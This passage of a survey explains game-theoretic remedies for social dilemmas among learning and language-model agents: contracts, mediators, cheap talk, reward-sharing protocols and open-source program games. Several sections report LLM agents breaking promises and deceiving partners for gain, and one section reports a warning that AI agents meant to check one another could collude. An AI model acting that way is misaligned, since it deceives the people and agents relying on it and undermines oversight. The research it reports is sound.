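A earns 5 − 1.1 = 3.9, which is more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. B cannot prevent this with its own promises, because it can offer A money but cannot fine A. Since either agent can secure nearly 4 points this way, and mutual cooperation yields only 6 in total, no pair of promises that leads to mutual cooperation is stable.

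Researchers have also trained agents to pay each other. *Learning to incentivize other learning agents* (Yang et al., 2020) introduced LIO, a method in which each agent learns what rewards to give the others by anticipating how those rewards will change the others' learning. Each agent still tries to maximise its own reward, so it may learn to pay its partner to cooperate while it defects itself, as A does above. It also needs a way to commit to paying. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that voluntary gifts, which an agent is free to withhold, cannot change a game's equilibria.

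Because a contract takes effect only if it is accepted as a whole, an agent cannot trim its own payment and still benefit from its partner's.

### Who gains from signing

Suppose two agents in the running example must decide whether to accept the contract with the 1.5-point fine, and each expects the other to avoid dominated actions afterwards. If both accept, each earns 3. If either rejects, they play the original game and earn 1 each. Accepting is weakly dominant, because it earns 3 instead of 1 if the partner accepts and makes no difference if the partner rejects.

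But the agent that writes the contract can demand a fee for signing. If A asks B for 2 points, B ends up with 3 − 2 = 1, the same as without a contract, and A gets 5. Christoffersen and colleagues' theory predicts this division. The most a proposer can get is the highest possible total minus what the others would earn without a contract, here 6 − 1 = 5. B must accept in equilibrium, even though it is indifferent. If it refused, A could persuade it with any bonus, however small, and would have no best offer because a smaller bonus would always leave A with more.

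B is no worse off than before, but it gets none of the 4 points that cooperation creates. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness could limit the transfers, although this may reduce the total.

### Two theorems about contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind lead to the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply from every point in the game onwards, even points that the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as an agent threatening not to clean a river when it would be paid enough to do so. Theorem 1 of Tewolde and colleagues, which covers all four remedies, guarantees only that at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to cooperation. Universal defection, with everyone rejecting the contract, is still an equilibrium.

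The two theorems make different assumptions:

| | Christoffersen and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a contract | One fixed agent | Every agent, followed by a vote |
| Payments | For actions and for signing | For actions |
| Outcomes covered | The highest total, even if some agents would need compensation | Any outcome that all agents prefer to an equilibrium of the original game |

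A single proposer that can charge for signing collects whatever the contract adds to the agents' total reward, so it has an incentive to propose the contract that adds the most. This incentive can disappear if the right to propose passes between agents. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in which the agents' actions determine who proposes next, and an equilibrium does not maximize the total reward.

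The two results differ on universal defection because they rest on different assumptions about how agents vote. In both models, agents vote simultaneously, and a contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. An agent that expects someone else to reject the contract cannot change the result, so rejecting it is also a best reply. Everyone may therefore reject a contract that would benefit them all. Christoffersen's group do not consider this possibility in their proof. They assume that an agent accepts any contract that leaves it better off, as if its own vote decided the matter. The assumption is reasonable, since accepting such a contract is weakly dominant, but it does not follow from subgame perfection alone. Tewolde's group do not make this assumption, so universal defection remains an equilibrium in their model.

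The contract in Tewolde's proof makes cooperation strictly dominant once everyone has signed. Each agent that cooperates collects a sum *M* from every other agent, which is more than it could gain by doing anything else. If all agents cooperate, these payments cancel out.

### Training agents to use contracts

Christoffersen's group tested contracts with two, four and eight learning agents in five environments: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars as they approach a merge. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, while a car loses 1.

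The researchers fixed the form of the contract in each environment, and the proposing agent chose a single number:

- In Cleanup, it chose a reward of up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste removed, which the other agents paid.
- In Harvest, it chose a fine of up to 10 points for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby.
- In Emergency Merge, the ambulance chose how much to pay each car for staying behind it.

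The agents therefore learned only how much to pay. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) describes learning both how much to pay and what to pay for as an open problem.

With ordinary training, a good contract can look bad at first because the agents haven't yet learned to respond to it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore developed a two-stage method called MOCA. In the first stage, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn to act under each. In the second, their behaviour in the game stays fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept.

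In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at all three group sizes. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, MOCA nearly always did at least as well as a central controller trained to choose every agent's action, and often much better. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where selfish agents did best. The grid was so large that they rarely got in each other's way, so a contract could improve little. In the public goods game, ordinary training with contracts worked better than MOCA in the larger groups.

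The groups of four and eight reached an equilibrium, but no contract available to them could make cooperation dominant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with *n* agents, each gets *n* if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. In a mixed group, defectors get *n* + 1 and cooperators get 0. The contract could fine a defector at most *n*, and the other agents shared the fine. Suppose four agents have signed a contract with a fine of 4, and one of them faces two cooperators and a defector. It gets a third of the defector's fine either way. Defecting earns it another 5 − 4 = 1, and cooperating earns it nothing more. Defection is therefore the better reply, although cooperation is best if everyone else cooperates.

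In the public goods game, the contracts could make cooperation dominant. Each agent chose how much of 1 point to invest, and the group shared 1.2 times the total investment equally. With eight agents, an agent that invested the whole point got 0.15 of it back, so a fine above 0.85 for withholding it made full investment dominant. The contracts allowed fines of up to 1.2.

The experiments also relaxed the requirement that every agent accept a contract. To help agents explore different contracts, the second stage of MOCA counted the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. In a group of eight, a contract could therefore take effect during training without the votes of the other five agents.

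### A mediator that acts for both agents

A mediator changes the game without any payments. Each agent in the running example can now cooperate, defect or delegate its choice to the mediator. The mediator follows a publicly known rule: it cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The agent earns:

| Agent's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
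|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating earns more than cooperating in every column. It earns the same as defecting in the first two columns and 2 points more in the third, so it is weakly dominant. If both agents delegate, they get the payoffs of mutual cooperation. Cooperating without the mediator is still a mistake, because the mediator defects against an agent that does so.

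Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since an agent gains nothing by delegating alone. But it also loses nothing, so experimenting is safer than in Stag Hunt. Ivanov and colleagues trained two agents and a mediator together in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The mediator learned from the total reward of the agents that delegated, without being given the rule. It learned to cooperate about 98% of the time when both agents delegated and about 1% of the time when only one did. The agents delegated in about 96% of rounds.

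Delegation also solves the enforcement problem without fines, because an agent that has delegated no longer controls its action and cannot defect. However, the agents must be able to trust the mediator, since a lone delegator would get 0 if the mediator cooperated on its behalf.

### Punishing those who stay out

In larger games, a mediator can punish agents that stay out, as well as withhold cooperation from them. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) describes a punishing mediator that uses the agents under its control to harm the others as much as possible. On a restaurant booking platform, for example, it would send every delegating customer to the restaurant that a non-delegating customer had chosen. This may support an equilibrium in which everyone delegates, but it hurts the delegating agents until everyone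 does.

Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, asks each agent to name an action and say whether it delegates. It then looks for an outcome that is better for the delegating agents as a group and leaves none of them worse off than the actions they named would. In the running example, if both agents name defection and delegate, the mediator has both cooperate, so each gets 3 points instead of 1. If both delegate but one names cooperation and the other defection, the mediator carries out those actions, because any change would harm the defector. Naming defection and delegating is therefore weakly dominant, and it leads to mutual cooperation.

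McAleer and colleagues compared the two mediators in a two-agent version of Cleanup, where each agent decided at the start of an episode whether to delegate for the whole episode. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, and both the average reward and the poorer agent's reward rose well above those in the game without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator, although it would also have produced full cooperation if both had delegated. When one agent tried delegating to it, the other usually had not, and both then received low rewards.

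### Free-riding on a mediator

With more than two agents, a mediator that helps a group containing only some of them creates a new reason to stay out. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with three agents who can each contribute 1 point to a fund, which doubles the money and splits it equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. Suppose the mediator contributes on behalf of the agents that delegate whenever there are at least two. If exactly two delegate, each of them gains 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, while the third agent gains 4/3 without contributing. The third agent would gain only 1 by joining, so it stays out. A Pareto mediator has the same problem in this game, because contributing benefits any two agents that delegate.

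The mediator can remove this temptation by cooperating less with a partial group. If two agents delegate, let it contribute for each of them with probability *p*. The agent that stays out then gains 4*p*/3 on average, which is no more than the 1 point from joining if *p* is at most 3/4. Delegating is then weakly dominant:

| Other agents that delegate | Agent delegates | Agent contributes nothing |
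|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | *p*/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4*p*/3 |

The table assumes agents that don't delegate contribute nothing. If one of them does contribute, both figures in the row rise by 2/3, so the comparison is unchanged.

A mediator that contributes only if everyone delegates would also make delegation weakly dominant, but learners would find it hard to discover the benefit. Suppose ten agents begin by choosing at random between contributing, keeping their money and delegating. For any one agent, the other nine all delegate in only about one round in 20,000. If the mediator also contributes when only some agents delegate, the benefit is easier to discover, and one defector does not end cooperation for everyone.

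Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator to find this balance by itself. It maximises its members' total reward under two constraints: on average, members must do at least as well as they would outside the group, and outsiders must do no better than they would inside it. Each constraint has a weight that grows while the agents' estimated rewards violate it. The mediator then gives more importance to the member's own reward, or counts the outsider's reward against its decision. The table shows the average reward in the one-round game as a percentage of the best possible:

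| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2% | 65.2% | 89.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 82.7% |
| 25 | 0% | 1.4% | 81.7% |

With three agents, the constrained mediator learned to contribute for a group of two with probability 0.77, close to the calculated limit of 0.75. In the larger groups, over 90% of agents delegated to the constrained mediator, compared with 12–16% for the unconstrained one.

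The length of the commitment also mattered in a version with many rounds. When three agents could leave the mediator after every round, they reached 14.5% of the best reward without the constraints and 47.8% with them. When each decision to delegate lasted ten rounds, they reached over 96% with or without the constraints. With a longer commitment, the mediator only has to make delegation worthwhile over the whole period, so it can reduce an agent's reward in one round and compensate the agent later.

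## What can communication change?

Contracts and mediators bind the agents that accept them, but most messages are not binding, so an agent can promise to cooperate and then defect. The effect of a message depends on the game, what the receiver already believes, and how far the message commits its sender.

### Promises that cost nothing

Cheap talk is the economists' term for non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. Suppose both agents in the running example announce that they will cooperate. The announcements leave the payoffs unchanged, so each agent still earns 1 more by defecting, whether or not it believes the other. If its partner responds to messages, an agent's only reason to choose its message carefully is to get the partner to cooperate while it defects, so a partner that understands this will ignore the message.

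In Stag Hunt, the best reply depends on what the partner does, so a message can change an agent's choice by changing its beliefs about the partner. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent whose partner stays with probability *p* earns 4*p* on average by staying and 2*p* + 1 by leaving, so staying is better if *p* is above 1/2. If a conversation raises each agent's estimate of *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, both will stay, and neither would then earn more by breaking its promise to stay.

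Even in a stag hunt, a promise to stay is weak evidence that a hunter will stay. A hunter who plans to leave for a hare earns 3 if its partner stays but only 1 if its partner leaves too, so it would also promise to stay. If hare hunters always earn 3, a hunter who plans to leave gains nothing by misleading its partner, so a promise to stay is easier to believe.

### How confident does a player have to be?

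The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma resembles Stag Hunt in this respect, because cooperating is a best reply to some partners and a mistake with others. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how confident a player must be. The player chooses between grim trigger and constant defection, and believes with probability *p* that the partner has chosen grim trigger. Grim trigger is the better choice if the discount factor γ is at least

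[ *p*(*g* − *l*) + *l* ] / [ *p*(1 + *g* − *l*) + *l* ]

Here *g* is the gain from defecting against a cooperator and *l* is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are measured in units of what mutual cooperation pays above mutual defection. In the running example that unit is 2 points, so *g* and *l* are both 1/2 and the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 2*p*):

| Belief that the partner uses grim trigger | Discount factor needed |
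|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.33 |

A player with a discount factor of 0.45 should therefore defect if it is 50% confident, and cooperate if a conversation raises its confidence to 75%.

Andres tested the theory on 132 students in Potsdam. Players got 90 points each for mutual cooperation, 80 each for mutual defection and 100 for defecting alone, and after each round the game continued with a probability of 75%. A lone cooperator got 70 points in some groups and 0 in others. This difference should matter only to a player who isn't certain that the partner will cooperate. By the formula, grim trigger is the better choice if the player puts the probability that the partner will cooperate above 1/3 when a lone cooperator gets 70, but above 4/5 when a lone cooperator gets 0.

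Some of the students could chat for a minute before each game. These students were more confident that their partner would cooperate, and they cooperated more, whether they risked getting 0 or 70. But they were still uncertain. Their average belief that their partner would cooperate stayed between one half and one, and by the last of five games those who risked getting 0 cooperated less than those who risked getting 70.

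### Language models that can talk

Messages have also helped language models most in coordination games. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), groups of four models played Stag Hunt with or without a chance to send one word first. In groups of four different models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3), the one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. Groups made up of two pairs from the same model families cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and always cooperated with them.

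Sometimes agents mainly need to avoid making conflicting plans. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents submitted plans for using a limited supply. Under the most competitive conditions, the share of rounds that stayed within the supply rose from 21.8% without conversation to 69.5% with it, and joint efficiency rose from 18.0% to 63.2%.

Madmoun and Lahlou's other game was harder. Four agents contributed tokens to a common pool for ten rounds and could pay to punish one another. The results depended on how much the pool multiplied the contributions:

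| Multiplier | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, the agents contributed more but ended up poorer. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. The success with the higher multiplier is less impressive. If four agents share the pool equally, an agent gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes when the multiplier is 1.6, but the whole token when the multiplier is four. An agent then loses nothing by contributing, so the messages didn't have to overcome a temptation to keep the tokens.

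Changed beliefs can't be the only reason messages affect language models. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models, one each from the Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma families, play 19,200 ten-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Harmony. Without messages, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When each could send one sentence before every round, this fell to 18.9%, and cooperation rose by 18 to 23 percentage points in every game, including Harmony, where cooperation is dominant.

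Harmony poses no dilemma, because an agent does best by cooperating whatever it expects its partner to do. The agent therefore has no strategic use for a promise, yet messages reduced switching between actions by 43.5 points, almost as much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Much of the effect came from Qwen and Granite, which without messages usually alternated mechanically between the two actions, even though cooperating was always better. Lorè and colleagues also replayed recorded games with altered messages and found that messages made Qwen's choices less random and its preferences steadier from round to round.

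### Ending a cycle of retaliation

Messages have a clearer strategic use when agents make mistakes. Suppose two agents play tit for tat in the running example, and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other retaliates while the first returns to cooperating. They then take turns defecting and average 2 points per round instead of 3. Another mistake can end this cycle, but it may leave them in mutual defection.

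*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports such cycles between copies of Gemma-3-12B. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 30 rounds without knowing how long it would last, and each intended action had a 10% chance of being reversed. In one game without messages, the two agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. They then retaliated out of step. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

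Agents told only to maximise their payoff returned to cooperation after 22% of mutual defections if they could write to each other, and after 9% if they could not. In one game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward", and both cooperated in round 18.

An agent can safely forgive a defection if it can tell a mistake from exploitation. Messages help only if they accurately describe what the sender will do, and these agents' messages usually did. After promising to cooperate, the payoff-maximising agents chose to defect only about 1% of the time.

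### Broken promises

Tirapongprasert and colleagues told other agents to deceive. These agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their messages carried almost no information about their next move. Deceiving gained them little in the two-player game, because a cheated partner can stop cooperating. In a simulated population where the more successful types spread, messages helped drive the deceivers out.

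The benevolent agents, which were instructed not to deceive or exploit anyone, tended to take over. In the published payoff table, they earned slightly more than the other two types against every type of partner, so their type was dominant among the three. But they intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds, so this doesn't make cooperation dominant.

In a simplified version of Clean Up with four agents, messages had the opposite effect. Each agent chose in every round whether to harvest or clean. The table shows the average payoff per round when one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones.

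| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Group total | 10.18 | 11.27 |

In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent had promised to clean. Its companions cleaned more than they did without messages, which raised the group's total. But the deceiver gained more than the group as a whole did, so its companions together ended up worse off than without messages. They could not punish it by withholding cooperation, because cleaning benefits everyone, including agents that never clean.

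Models also break promises without being told to deceive. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six one-round games for three to five players. They assigned each model a public announcement, showed it what the others had announced, and let it choose its action privately. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, and their written reasoning mostly did not acknowledge breaking a promise.

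The researchers, not the models, chose the announcements behind that figure, and they tried every possible combination, including some where breaking the promise helped everyone. If a group needs one volunteer and nobody has announced that they will volunteer, an agent that breaks its word and volunteers helps the others. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the models would lie of their own accord. Their response to incentives is more informative. In the games with two actions, they broke promises more than 70% of the time when they could gain by it. This is what theory predicts for a one-round game, where a broken promise has no later consequences.

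Simulated populations can sustain cooperation with unreliable signals if something else also supports cooperation. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), agents signal before playing a game like the running example and sometimes act at random. Cooperation survives, but the agents also interact within a network, which helps cooperators benefit from one another.

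### Messages that carry a reward

A message can affect what an agent learns more directly if the receiver adds it to its own reward. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, developed a protocol of this kind called MATE. After each step of the game, the agents do the following:

1. Each agent checks whether things are going at least as well as it expected. It adds its reward to the discounted value it now expects from the future, and subtracts the value it expected before.
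2. If the result is zero or more, it thanks its neighbours by sending each a token worth *x*.
3. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. If the result is zero or more, it sends back *x*. Otherwise it sends back −*x*.
4. Each agent learns from its own reward, plus *x* if anyone thanked it, plus the lowest reply it received.

Taking the lowest reply means that one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to penalise an agent, even if the others are content.

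*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how this changes the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators each send a thank-you token worth *x* and accept the other's, so each gains 2*x*. A lone defector also sends a token, but the exploited partner rejects it. The partner still gains *x*, and the defector loses *x*. Two defectors exchange nothing. In the running example, cooperation is then better against a cooperator if 3 + 2*x* > 4 − *x*, and against a defector if *x* > 1. Cooperation is therefore dominant whenever *x* is greater than 1.

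This calculation assumes that cooperators pass the check and pairs of defectors fail it. But the check compares rewards with expectations, and a reward that merely matches expectations counts as an improvement. An agent that has come to expect 1 point from mutual defection therefore passes when it gets 1. This may help explain why a simpler version of MATE, which compares each reward with the average so far, ended in mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The version described above learned to cooperate. It also did better than the other methods in the Coin Game, and in a harvesting game with twelve agents it kept its gains while the others' results declined.

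A fixed token also has to suit the size of the rewards. If every payoff in the running example became ten times as large, the token would have to exceed 10. Altmann's group therefore designed a successor, DRIVE, in which the agents exchange differences in reward:

1. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours its latest reward.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
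3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts the same difference from its own. An agent with several neighbours uses the lowest difference.

Suppose an agent keeps defecting against a cooperator in the running example. It reports 4, the partner's average is 0, and the difference is −4. The two swap payoffs, leaving the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 4. The table compares this with MATE using a token of 1.1.

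| Reward the agent learns from | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| MATE, agent cooperates | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| MATE, agent defects | 2.9 | 1 |
| DRIVE, agent cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| DRIVE, agent defects | 0 | 1 |

Altmann and colleagues prove that the swap makes cooperation dominant in any two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, but the full swap happens only when the exploitation is repeated. If one agent defects once after long mutual cooperation, its partner's average is still close to 3. The difference is then about −1, and the defector keeps about 3, hardly less than it would have got by cooperating.

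The researchers raised, lowered and varied the rewards during training, in four different patterns. DRIVE's results barely changed under three of them, and under the fourth they dipped and recovered. MATE did much worse in almost every case, sometimes worse than agents with no protocol. *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange* proposes another remedy, in which the token's value adapts and agents penalise themselves for inequality.

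All these protocols change the reward an agent learns from, and cooperation is dominant only under that changed reward. An owner who cares about the original score could have their agent ignore the tokens. Phan and colleagues tested groups in which one agent left the protocol. With four agents in the Coin Game, the group did worse than with full participation but better than without the protocol. With twelve harvesters, the group did no worse than with full participation. These results measure the group's performance, so they don't show whether the agent that left did better for itself.

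DRIVE also depends on honest reports. A lone defector that doesn't report its 4 points keeps all of them. With only two agents, it loses nothing by staying silent, because the reply would have lowered its reward. Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent agent gains no stable advantage because it forgoes the benefits of the exchange, but that reason doesn't apply in this case. They acknowledge as a weakness that a false reply can penalise an innocent neighbour.

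### Announcements that commit the sender

Suppose that an agent cannot go back on its announcement. It announces its next action, and its partner then chooses a reply. The effect depends on the game:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner defects whatever the agent announces. The agent gets 0 if it has committed to cooperating and 1 if it has committed to defecting, so it commits to defecting.
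- In Stag Hunt, an agent that commits to staying makes staying the partner's best reply, and both earn 4.
- In Chicken, an agent that commits to defecting forces its partner to cooperate. The agent earns 4 and the partner 1.

Commitment therefore removes fear but not greed. If the agents in Chicken take turns announcing, each averages 2.5 points, which is less than the 3 each would get if both always cooperated.

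Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, trained agents that alternated between announcing and replying. Each outcome gave an agent scores on several objectives, such as speed and cost, so the games were not standard social dilemmas. Agents that were trying to cooperate learned faster when they could communicate, and selfish agents sometimes settled into a cycle of policies.

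Such a cycle can be good for both agents. In one example, each agent receives two scores per round and values the product of their averages. When the agents choose the same action, both get (10, 2) or both get (2, 10), depending on the action. Repeating one action is worth 10 × 2 = 20 to each agent, but alternating together between (10, 2) and (2, 10) gives averages of 6 and 6, which are worth 36.

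To solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent needs to commit to a reply to its partner's action instead of committing to an action. If it could bind itself to cooperate if and only if its partner does, the partner would get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. When both agents choose at the same time, neither can wait to see what the other does, but they can still make such commitments if each can read the other's decision procedure.

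### Programs that read each other

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player submits a computer program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes Tennenholtz's best-known example, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise.

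This copy program is not weakly dominant in the full game, where players can submit many other programs. If the partner's program cooperates only with programs that always cooperate, the copy program earns 1, while a program that always cooperates earns 3. The copy program would be weakly dominant if the only alternatives were always cooperating and always defecting. The running example would then have the same payoffs as with the mediator that cooperates only if both agents delegate, where delegating was weakly dominant.

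No program is a dominant strategy. Whatever program a player submits, the partner might have submitted one that defects against exactly that program and cooperates with some alternative. The player then earns at most 1, but would have earned at least 3 with the alternative. Like repetition, reading each other's programs does make cooperation an equilibrium. If both players submit the copy program, each earns 3 and would earn at most 1 with any other program. It is also an equilibrium for both to submit programs that always defect.

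The copy program is also brittle. If two players write it with different spacing, the texts don't match and both programs defect. Researchers have developed several alternatives that depend less on the exact text.

A program called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each must prove that the other cooperates before it cooperates itself. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true.

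A lone defector can never exploit DupocBot, and two copies of DupocBot form an equilibrium. DupocBot isn't dominant either, because against a program that always cooperates, it cooperates and earns 3, when defecting would earn 4.

**Simulation.** A program can run the other program and copy its choice. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. One solution is for each program to cooperate immediately with a small probability and simulate otherwise. The chain of simulations then eventually ends in cooperation, which each program copies in turn. If this probability is 5%, a partner that always defects earns 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 points on average, far less than the 3 points from cooperating.

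Programs can also cooperate based on a single number that measures how similar they are, which is much less information than their full code.

Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency between programs. In their model, each program receives a belief about the other, which may be vague. If the belief reveals nothing, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged in evolving populations. They regard this partly as a danger, since AI agents that are supposed to check one another might collude. A designer could make collusion harder by limiting what the agents know about each other.

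### Programs written by language models

Most learned agents have no short source code to show, but language models can write programs to play for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled.

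Errors at this rate need not remove the incentive to cooperate. Suppose a partner cooperates with 88% of conditional cooperators and, by mistake, with 12% of defectors. Submitting a conditional cooperator instead of a defector then raises the partner's chance of cooperating by 76 percentage points. In the running example, the player gains 0.76 × 3 = 2.28 points on average from this increase and gives up at most 1 point by cooperating.

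Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game and could read its opponent's code while playing. The agents then saw the results and the opposing program and wrote new programs, ten times in all. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

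The programs relied most on reading code at the start and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. Each match had ten rounds, so the agents could cooperate by responding to past moves. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that transparency itself produced cooperation. In simulated evolution, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both the honest and the deceptive agents.

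*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to approximately interpret another agent's policy. This avoids the need for exact proofs but gives up their guarantee against exploitation.

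## Do language-model agents cooperate when the rules make it pay?

Language models can follow the rules of a game without training in it, so researchers can give the same models a repeated game, a mediator or a contract and compare the results. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four social dilemmas, first with no remedy and then with one at a time.

### Four games and six models

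In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point to give the other player 2. In its public goods game, each of three players either keeps 1 point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point from their own contribution. The trust game is the one described earlier, between an investor and a partner who can share the returns or keep them.

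The fourth game, the Traveler's Dilemma, is a price war between two sellers, who each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Two sellers who both name 5 earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by naming 4 instead, and the same incentive to undercut exists at every matching price above 2. No price is dominant, because the best reply to 5 is 4 and the best reply to 4 is 3.

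The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own total points, and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on to stop the models from relying on familiar action names. Each model gave a probability for each action, and the researchers' program sampled its move from those probabilities.

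In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. Models kept the same partners under repetition but met new ones each round under reputation. For reputation, Tewolde's group tested a short record of a partner's recent games and a full record that also included the histories of the players that partner had met. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and all of them voted on which to use. The experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions.

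A score of 0 means the models earned what they would have if everyone had defected, and 1 means they earned what they would have if everyone had cooperated. The table gives the average over all models.

| Remedy | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
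| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, full record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a remedy, five of the six models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

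A high average trust score shows only that investors trusted their partners. The two players together earn 20 whenever the investor trusts, whether or not the partner shares, and 8 whenever the investor refuses.

With contracts, a single model can score above 1 because the others pay it. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 across the four games. Claude, which Tewolde's group describe as sometimes "overly nice", averaged only 0.56.

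### What happens when better-scoring models spread

People who deploy agents may switch to whichever model earns the most. CoopEval simulates this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary theory in which types that earn more than average become more common. The simulation starts with equal shares of the six models and repeats two steps 1,000 times:

1. It multiplies each model's share by exp(0.1 × *u*), where *u* is the model's average payoff against the current population.
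2. It rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.

If one model earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5% with each repetition. After 50 repetitions, the ratio is nearly 150 times as large.

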